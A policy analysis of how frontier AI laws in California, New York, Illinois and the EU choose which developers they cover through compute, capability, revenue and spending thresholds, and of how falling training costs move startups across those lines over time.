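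The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June for two reasons. One was a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce that developers were in a "catch-22", because they had to certify a model's safety before training it but couldn't know whether it was safe until afterward. The Senate committee had rejected this interpretation in April. Under the bill, a developer only had to determine before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model with safeguards in place. The Chamber was right, though, that certifying a model this early would be hard.

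The Assembly committee's other reason was that the bill treated models above the line as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. This is hard to reconcile with the usual defense of a compute line, which is that compute only selects the models to test and those found harmless are then exempted. Removing the exemption placed no burden on startups because of the $100 million condition, but it would have burdened them heavily in a law that covered cheap models by capability.

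### A startup's objections, one at a time

Startups' main objection is that a capability threshold stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. Ball wrote in February 2024 that almost every week new open models were matching GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters, and that efficiency was "the name of the game" in open-source AI. A law that covered any model with a given level of performance would therefore cover startups as well as large companies. In a statement that appears in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, accused the bill's authors of wanting to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

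If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slow end of the range in *The Closing Window*, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. If chips also get cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the training cost would fall from $70 million to about $1 million. Many startups and some university groups could afford that, so a capability threshold fixed in 2024 would cover them.

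Supporters of the bar can accept all this and answer that a dangerous ability is no safer for being cheap to develop. This is a strong answer if the bar marks a dangerous ability. But SB 1047's bar marked a general level of performance, which legislators chose before anyone knew whether models at that level could do serious harm. The Assembly committee thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of it. A bar set in 2024 would by now cover a large number of models, most of them probably harmless by the bill's definition, and the exemption would have had to apply to nearly all of them.

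Chamber of Progress' *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* also raised the concern that if extra performance brings extra regulation, a new company has a reason not to outperform older models. The concern seems minor for a company selling access to a model, since customers pay for performance, but it is more serious for a volunteer project that earns nothing from a higher score.

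Another problem is that a developer may not know whether the law applies until training ends, and a startup that spends most of its money on one run wants to know beforehand. Wiener said, in a statement the Senate committee quoted, that a model's average performance follows predictably from its training compute, while its performance on any single task is harder to predict. Ball agreed that developers can forecast coarse benchmark scores fairly well but not each specific ability. In 2024, then, a startup could usually have predicted whether its model would reach the bar, but it had much less chance of predicting whether the model would have a hazardous capability, which the exemption depended on.

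The bill gave developers some protection against bad forecasts. Under the April text, a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A startup whose model performed unexpectedly well could also argue that nobody would "reasonably" have expected it to reach the threshold. But forecasting has since become harder. A small amount of reasoning training can now raise scores sharply, as OpenAI's o1 showed, so compute is a less reliable guide to how capable a model will be.

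Benchmarks were the weakest part of the clause. The AI Alliance complained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill left them undefined. The Senate committee, though otherwise sympathetic to the bill, also asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". It asked Wiener to clarify this, and he promised to work on it. Startups also had no existing model to compare with. The largest known training runs had used about 10^25 operations when legislators wrote the clause, so a startup would have had to estimate the scores of a model trained with ten times that much compute.

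Developers can also game benchmarks. A company that wants to look impressive can train on material close to the test questions, and one that wants to avoid regulation can hold down its scores on the tests regulators use. The "otherwise similar general capability" paragraph in the February text would have caught a developer who held down its scores, but only by giving regulators the vague discretion that alarmed startups, which can plan for a precise list of tests more easily than for a general standard. An agency could reduce gaming by keeping some test questions secret and replacing them regularly, though a startup would then have to rely on the agency to learn its result.

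In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the fear was far out of proportion to the clause, arguing that none of the open models then available met the definition of a covered model. That was a good answer in early 2024, but it was less reassuring to anyone planning for 2027.

The last objection is about the duties themselves, which legislators wrote with large laboratories in mind. Before training, the developer of a covered model without an exemption had to:

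- secure the model against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hackers
- be able to shut the model down completely
- write a safety protocol with tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat, including tests in which experts modify the model to bring out dangerous abilities
- follow guidance from federal and state agencies, as well as industry best practices

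The later requirements were a yearly certification by a senior officer and reports of any safety incident. OpenAI has departments for this work, but a company spending $1 million on its training run does not.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, argued against the bill in a submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). Open-source developers worried most about the shutdown rule, since they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The Assembly committee answered that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, and its amendments made this explicit. This resolved the shutdown concern but left in place the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which matters more for open weights because a developer can't add safeguards after release.

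Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* predicted that the bill would soon cover several harmless models and that their developers could not release them openly. The early text addressed this by letting developers release models that qualified for the exemption with open weights. After June, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold still had to meet every duty and show reasonable care, so the prediction became more plausible for the few open models that cost over $100 million.

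Supporters generally replied that the duties were light and startups had nothing to fear. The Assembly committee called them "not onerous", and Accountable AI's *SB 1047* found the predicted harm to startups and open-weight models unconvincing. But the committee's first reason was that the bill only applied to models costing over $100 million. That reason doesn't apply to a pure capability test. If such a test covers a startup with a $1 million model, it needs lighter duties for small developers, an exemption like the one the committee deleted, or a public body that does the testing for them.

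### The EU's mixed test

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to make the case, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

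The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Annex XIII criteria include benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, what tools it can use and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, which a startup could reach with one popular product. The presumption doesn't lead automatically to designation, but the Commission can cite it as a reason to designate. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

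For most small developers this is easier than SB 1047's performance clause, because they can check their compute and normally stop there. The burden falls on those near the threshold. A startup that trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, then either comply or argue that the rules shouldn't apply to its model. Its argument should get stronger as the leading models improve, since the legal test compares its model with them. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25, more and more developers will be above it but well behind the most advanced models, and will depend on a procedure that lawmakers described as exceptional.

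A startup that matches the leading models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside the presumption but still meets the underlying definition, so regulators could designate it at any time.

### A fixed bar or a moving one

SB 1047's 2024 threshold and the EU's definition are both capability tests, but they treat startups very differently over time. SB 1047's threshold is fixed, so fewer serious developers stay below it each year. The EU's rises with the most advanced models, so it exempts everyone behind the current leaders, however capable their models are. Hooker's yearly percentile would also produce a moving threshold.

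The argument for raising the threshold as the best models improve is that new dangers appear first in those models, so by the time a startup reaches the same level, somebody has already tested similar ones. This works well as long as the tests find no serious danger. But if a leading model turns out to give real help with biological weapons, a startup that matches it two years later may be far enough behind the new leaders to escape the duties altogether, even though its model has the same dangerous ability. The Commission's power to designate models doesn't clearly solve this, because it also depends on a comparison with the most advanced models.

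A fixed threshold has no such gap, but it covers a growing number of harmless models unless they can be exempted. The limited duty exemption would have allowed that. As long as leading models kept passing their tests and their developers kept claiming exemptions, the capability level at which a startup had to do its own testing would have risen too. Once a leading model failed, that level would have stayed at that of the best model anyone had shown to be safe.

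The table shows how these rules apply to three startups in 2027. Each uses less than 10^25 FLOP and spends less than $100 million to train its model.

| Coverage rule | Model well below the 2024 bar | Model at the 2024 bar, behind today's leaders | Model equal to today's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2024 bar, no exemption | Spared | Full duties | Full duties |
| Fixed 2024 bar with the limited duty exemption | Spared | Spared if a stronger model has an exemption | Full duties until tests rule out hazardous capabilities |
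| EU test | Spared | Spared unless its reach leads to designation | Commission can designate it |
| SB 1047's final text | Spared | Spared | Spared |

Most startups and nearly all volunteer projects will be in the first two columns. For them, the early SB 1047 with its exemption and the EU's test differ much less than the fight over the bill suggests, if some larger company has claimed an exemption. The main disagreement is about the startup in the last column, which defenders of a capability test most want to cover because nobody has yet shown that models at its level are safe. Wiener's June amendment excluded it because it had not spent $100 million.

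## The case for looking at the company: revenue and spending tests

SB 1047's $100 million condition was based on what a developer spent on a single model, while a company test would be based on the developer's overall finances. The best-known advocate of a revenue test is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and so has a financial stake in how laws treat them. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, and Matt Perault, who heads its AI policy work, make the argument at length in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025).

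### Revenue and the ability to comply

Legislators often tell a16z that they don't mean to regulate startups, and ask how to exempt them. Some have tried training-cost thresholds, assuming that only a large company can build an expensive model. Appenzeller and Perault compare this with construction, where an expensive building is normally built by a large developer that knows what it cost. But several companies may contribute to one AI model, and possibly none of them knows the total cost.

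Suppose a startup spends $10 million on fine-tuning and relies on pre-training data that cost another company $40 million. A $30 million threshold covers the startup if the law adds the two figures, and exempts it if the law counts only the startup's own spending. The startup may not be able to find out the total.

A regulator could defend any of three figures as the cost of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning one of Meta's open Llama models on worked solutions that a DeepSeek model had generated. Appenzeller and Perault think the final training run cost less than $1,000. The research behind the worked solutions very likely cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research and development on the models involved comes to something like $1 billion.

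They also think spending is a poor guide to a company's size. By their estimate, as much as 90% of a model's real cost comes before the final training run, in data work, experiments and failed attempts, and a startup that wants to compete has to raise that money. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between the two, Appenzeller describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background, that spent much of their funding on computing. Some small teams have raised more than $100 million, and a spending threshold at that level would put them in the same category as Google.

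A revenue test uses a figure that companies already record, so nobody has to trace where a company's model came from. Revenue is also evidence that customers are using the product, and it pays for lawyers and auditors. Under this test, a young company could build its model first and take on regulatory duties after it had succeeded in the market.

The point about ability to pay is stronger than the one about measurement. A law can avoid much of the remixing problem by counting only the compute that each developer used itself, although that leaves the gap for distilled models. Standards would also help, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for writing them. Appenzeller also calls any compute number in a law a "time bomb", because chips keep getting faster until a hobbyist can reach it. Hobbyists are still a fairly long way from 10^26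 operations. Appenzeller puts Nvidia's H100 at about four quadrillion operations per second, and at that speed a single chip would need almost 800 years.

A revenue test also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Appenzeller and Perault suggest looking at the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill on the market power of online platforms, or at the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. They reject a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold, which many startups would exceed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to $100 billion in revenue in 2025, so the Texas threshold would have exempted two of the leading AI developers along with the startups.

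### Regulating the whole operation

Dean Ball, the newsletter writer who criticized compute lines in 2024, later made a different argument for a company test with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that much of the danger comes from how a developer runs its whole operation, which rules about individual models can miss. For example, a company might guard its models well but let a foreign government steal the secret algorithm behind them. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal process meant to catch one.

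Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous information about biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the agent could get that information from the weaker model. A company could also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and together they could be as dangerous as one large model even if each fell below a compute threshold.

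A rule about models also requires regulators to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to tools, so any definition will either require paperwork for trivial changes or miss important ones. A rule about companies could instead require each developer to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems. US law often regulates banks at the company level, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one product at a time, since what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug doesn't usually make it more dangerous.

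They object that capability tests give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending to decide whether regulation applies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, but a threshold that high would exempt startups. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

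This argument is more useful for deciding what a law should require than whom it should cover, because a ten-person startup can also lose an algorithm to a spy. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such startups out because they expect the new and most worrying risks to appear at the few companies building the most advanced systems, which is roughly what defenders of a compute threshold believe. They accept that a law could use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate each company's whole operation, which they call a sensible intermediate step.

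### How the states combine compute and revenue

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, covers developers based on compute and sets their obligations based on revenue. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety framework. The others mainly have to publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. CSIS omits this lower tier when it describes the law as covering only developers that meet both conditions.

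A startup could end up in the lower tier. If 10^26 operations now cost about $30 million, as Heim and Koessler's figures imply, a well-funded company with no sales could reach that threshold.

The legislature reached this design through several rounds of amendments in 2025. In early July the bill covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the state's Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation from 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, proposed adding a $100 million revenue condition to spare smaller startups. The bill would then have covered only developers that met both conditions, so a startup with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under it, however much compute it used.

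The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that addressed objections from the bill's opponents. The revenue threshold rose to $500 million, so a company earning $300 million would no longer have full duties. The September text also gave light duties to developers below the threshold, whom the July amendments would have exempted. The final law is therefore slightly stricter than the July version for a startup that trains a very large model before it has many customers.

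Another amendment excluded models below the compute line. The July version gave large developers duties for all of their general-purpose models, though they could leave harmless ones out of their safety protocols if they explained why. That was close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. The final duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so even a developer with billions in revenue has no such duties for a model trained with less compute.

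The September text also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Leaving changes to the legislature protects startups from a sudden change by an agency, but it also keeps California from reacting quickly if a small developer's model turns out to be dangerous. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed at that time."

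New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test. It applied to developers whose computing costs passed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026, the state switched to the revenue test in California's SB 53. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly now define a large frontier developer in nearly the same words as SB 53.

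| Law | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Also had over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | July 2026 | January 2027, with some duties of large developers from January 2028 |

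The small differences matter little to most startups. New York exempts universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and doesn't apply to developers below the revenue figure.

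### SB 27 and the billion-dollar test

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit how much of their computing power the biggest developers can use for AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that the bill covers developers who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

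SB 27's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, yet the bill exempts more startups. A company that spends $80 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, but SB 27 wouldn't cover it. Nearly all of SB 27's protection for small developers comes from its spending test, which lets the legislature write much heavier restrictions and use a lower compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects critics to say that bills like this favor the leading laboratories, and replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies the bills would hold back.

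The wording leaves some room for evasion. Lifland and colleagues note that only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion, so a company could stay under that threshold by doing more of its research on smaller models. A large laboratory could also let startups do research with its models and benefit from the results. Startups might welcome the business, but such arrangements would make the bill less effective.

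### Rich laboratories without revenue

A laboratory could raise $4 billion, spend $1.5 billion a year and sell nothing. If it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and used it only internally, a pure revenue test would exempt it completely, although it could easily afford lawyers. SB 53 would cover it in part. As a frontier developer, the laboratory would have to report serious safety incidents, but it would have to publish a report only when it made a model available to others. It would not have to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, because that requirement applies only to large developers.

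A spending test covers this laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version could cover it in the laboratory's first year, because it includes planned spending. A spending test also avoids most of a16z's objection about remixed models, since it counts a company's annual spending and doesn't require dividing a model's cost among its contributors. Appenzeller's small teams that have raised a little over $100 million would be far below $1 billion. A law could also cover any developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold. If both thresholds were high, this would close the gap without affecting ordinary startups.

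Revenue can also grow faster than a company's staff. Appenzeller and Perault mention a small firm that reached a $500 million annual run rate after about 15 months, and complain that California would put it in the same category as Google and Meta. A run rate is recent revenue projected over a full year, while SB 53 uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year. If the firm's monthly revenue rose steadily from zero, it would have taken in only about $310 million over the 15 months, so it would still be below the threshold and have some time to prepare. The law also would not apply to the firm unless it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

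### Subsidiaries and free models

Counting affiliates prevents a large company from putting its AI work in a small subsidiary to avoid the revenue test. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A 20-person laboratory inside a group with $20 billion in revenue is therefore a large developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. This seems fair, since the parent company can pay for compliance.

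It is less clear how a revenue test would treat a startup in which a large technology company holds a minority stake. Such a stake often comes without control, in which case the investor's revenue wouldn't count. If the investor later takes control, the startup could move into the top tier without gaining any customers. If a venture capital firm controls several startups, their revenues could also be added together, so founders have reason to check this before they sell a majority stake.

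A spending test needs a similar rule, or a company could divide its research budget among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and they think it would be obvious in AI because so few companies work at the frontier.

A revenue test can also miss widely used open-weight models. Appenzeller and Perault treat revenue as evidence that people use a product, but a developer can earn nothing from a free model that millions of people use. Under SB 53, a free release still counts as deployment, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish the short report. It doesn't need a safety framework unless it and its affiliates earn enough from other products, as Meta does from advertising.

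Other companies may earn money by hosting the free model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or build on other people's models aren't frontier developers under the New York law. The host therefore has no duties despite its revenue, while the model's developer has only light duties because it has no revenue. This is a good result for volunteer projects, few of which could afford 10^26 operations anyway. It is harder to defend for a well-funded laboratory that releases a powerful model free to gain users.

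### Foreign developers and cheap dangerous models

The state laws also apply to foreign companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois. SB 53's revenue test isn't limited to American sales, so a Chinese group that earns nearly all of its money at home can count as a large developer.

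This would be difficult to enforce. A private foreign company may not publish its accounts, and one that only posts weights online may have no staff or property in the United States. Outsiders may find it easier to estimate an open-weight model's training compute than its developer's revenue, especially if the developer has published the number of training tokens. In practice, revenue often doesn't matter because the model falls below the compute threshold. Kimi K2, for example, took roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations to train, so the law wouldn't cover it whatever Moonshot AI's revenue was. Appenzeller argues that rules on American developers do little for safety while anyone can download strong foreign models. That problem affects every coverage rule, including the revenue test he prefers.

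Company tests work least well for a small developer whose model is dangerous, such as a startup with $5 million in revenue whose model gives real help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously, but say the leading companies would still need special rules because their systems would pose further risks. They add that a separate company test might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous ability.

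Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long, and admit they don have a very good answer if it doesn't. They think government restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, whoever built the model.

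## How better algorithms move models across each line

Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubt about small firms depends mostly on timing. A startup can train a dangerous model once it can afford the compute, and the compute required keeps falling as researchers find better methods and data.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of performance needs. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, an ability that first took C0 operations will take this many after t years:

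C = C0 / g^t

Computation also gets cheaper. If a dollar buys h times as many operations each year, the cost of training a model with that ability falls from its original K0 to:

K = K0 / (g × h)^t

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took just over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, and that the price of compute falls by a factor of h = 1.3 each year, the figure in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. If g is 3, training a model with the same ability three years later takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and about $1.7 million. If g is 6, it takes 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and about $210,000. A startup with $5 million for its training run has to wait for the cost to fall 20-fold, which takes about 2.2 years if g is 3 and 1.5 years if g is 6.

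The exact value of h matters much less than that of g. The doubling time that Heim and Koessler cite gives h = 1.39 a year, which would lower the three-year cost at g = 3 only from $1.7 million to $1.4 million.

Training costs have fallen at a similar pace in the past. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell about 3.8-fold a year, close to the 3.9-fold assumed in the example at g = 3. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a drop of about 3.2-fold a year.

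### Who each rule covers, year by year

The table adds two developers to the example: a laboratory that spends $100 million on a training run and a university group that spends $500,000. Each trains one model a year on a constant budget, using the latest methods. The fixed capability test covers any model with the original ability, and the moving test covers any model that matches the best model of its year.

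| Years since the ability first appeared | Cost of training it, g = 3 | Cost of training it, g = 6 | Fixed line at 10^26 FLOP | Fixed capability test, g = 3 | Fixed capability test, g = 6 | Moving capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| 1 | $26 million | $13 million | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
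| 2 | $6.6 million | $1.6 million | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory and startup | Laboratory |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $210,000 | Laboratory | Laboratory and startup | All three | Laboratory |
| 4 | $430,000 | $27,000 | Laboratory | All three | All three | Laboratory |

Better algorithms reduce the compute that the ability requires, but they don't push the startup over a compute line. Its $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the first year, and only cheaper chips can increase that. At h = 1.3, the startup could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP after about 2.6 years, but it would need more than 11 years to afford 10^26. The compute required for the ability falls below 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years at g = 3 and after 1.3 years at g = 6, which is why some people want to lower compute lines over time.

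The startup in the example reaches the ability with between 7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's line. A fixed capability test would cover it from then on, but it would not meet SB 53's $500 million revenue condition, however good its methods were.

### How researchers measure g

The early measurements come from image recognition, which had one widely used benchmark for years. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study, with data up to 2022, found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

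For language models, the usual estimate until recently was about threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. Barnett was still using it in July 2025. Researchers had trouble improving on this estimate because most language benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Developers were also improving their methods and buying more compute at the same time, so it was hard to tell which had raised the scores.

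*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, because individual benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Each model gets a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, both fitted to 1,324 actual scores. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve and is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. GPT-4, as released in March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

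To separate methods from compute, they used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives g = e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

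The range around that estimate runs from 1 to 50, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimate of g is about 5 using the first Llama generation, 4 using the second, and 20 using Llama 3.1. Compute seems to help less in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods account for more of the industry's progress in the equation. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but couldn't find a good reason to exclude it. Each of the three generations has four models, so the sixfold estimate depends heavily on 12 models from one company.

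The startup in the example would wait more than 11 years at g = 1, which means no algorithmic progress, and less than nine months at g = 50. The low end is hard to believe given the other evidence, but a legislature that used g = 6 to write a schedule of falling compute lines into law could still be badly wrong.

Ho and colleagues also calculated g for the models that got the most capability out of their compute, whether or not they were the best overall, and found a value of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This estimate may be more relevant to small developers, who compete by being efficient. With g = 9, the startup's wait falls to about 15 months.

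Both estimates exclude distilled models because a distilled model gets some of its ability from compute that its developer didn't spend on the final training run. That makes sense for measuring algorithms, but if a law doesn't count the teacher model's compute, the counted compute needed to reach a given capability may fall faster than these estimates suggest.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models appeared a few months later and probably explain much of the increase. The method used to detect this acceleration isn't reliable enough to trigger a legal change by itself, since in simulations with no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

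Pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so measuring it doesn't solve the problem. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic ran the capability tests with different settings, so small differences don't mean much. Still, a regulator who estimated g from loss would have missed most of the progress across the three Claude models.

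### The price of using a model is a different number

Reports that AI is getting 10 or 100 times cheaper each year are usually about the price of using a finished model. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

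The rate at which costs fall varies a lot from case to case. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas a decline of 13-fold a year would have produced a drop of about 40-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study it cites found a decline of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

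None of these figures can replace g × h, because a company can lower its price by serving the model more efficiently, switching customers to a smaller model or accepting less profit. None of these changes makes it cheaper for a newcomer to train a model from scratch. Using 13 for g × h in the training cost formula would reduce the cost of an ability that initially takes $100 million to train to about $46,000 after three years, compared with the estimate of $1.7 million at g = 3.

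The price of use also matters, because once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can use the model without training their own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. That is sooner than the $5 million startup could train its own at either g = 3 or g = 6. A rule that covers developers who train models can slow the spread of an ability only if the developers whose models already have it keep their weights private.

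### Small developers catch up with the past

The startup in the table only reaches what the laboratory could do about two years earlier, even though it appears to be closing in. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps rich developers.

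One analysis divides developers into three groups: large investors at the frontier, secondary companies with substantial budgets, and individuals, academics or small collaborations with very little compute. For simplicity, it assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers have access only to the abilities of models they train themselves. Under these assumptions, large investors reach each new ability first, followed by secondary companies and eventually the smallest groups, by which time the large investors have moved on to newer abilities.

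In the earlier example, the laboratory's budget is 20 times the startup's, and each year both get 3.9 times as much out of a dollar as the year before. The startup matches the laboratory's first model after 2.2 years, but by then the laboratory can train a model that would originally have cost $2 billion. The startup therefore stays 2.2 years behind indefinitely.

In practice, large developers have also increased their budgets. If the laboratory quadrupled its training budget every year and the startup stayed at $5 million, the startup would need 2.2 years to match the laboratory's first model, 3.2 years to match the next year's model, and 4.2 years to match the one after that.

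The Rosetta Stone scale gives a rough sense of this gap in real models. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer that never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's would take around three and a half years. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year because their developers were also adding compute.

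This supports the argument that regulators should watch the largest developers most closely. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a leading developer discovers an ability and when groups with fewer resources gain it. They want leading companies to warn governments during this period and to use their better models to build defenses, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In the example, governments would have 18 to 26 months before a developer with a $5 million budget could train a model with the same ability, or less if somebody released the original model's weights.

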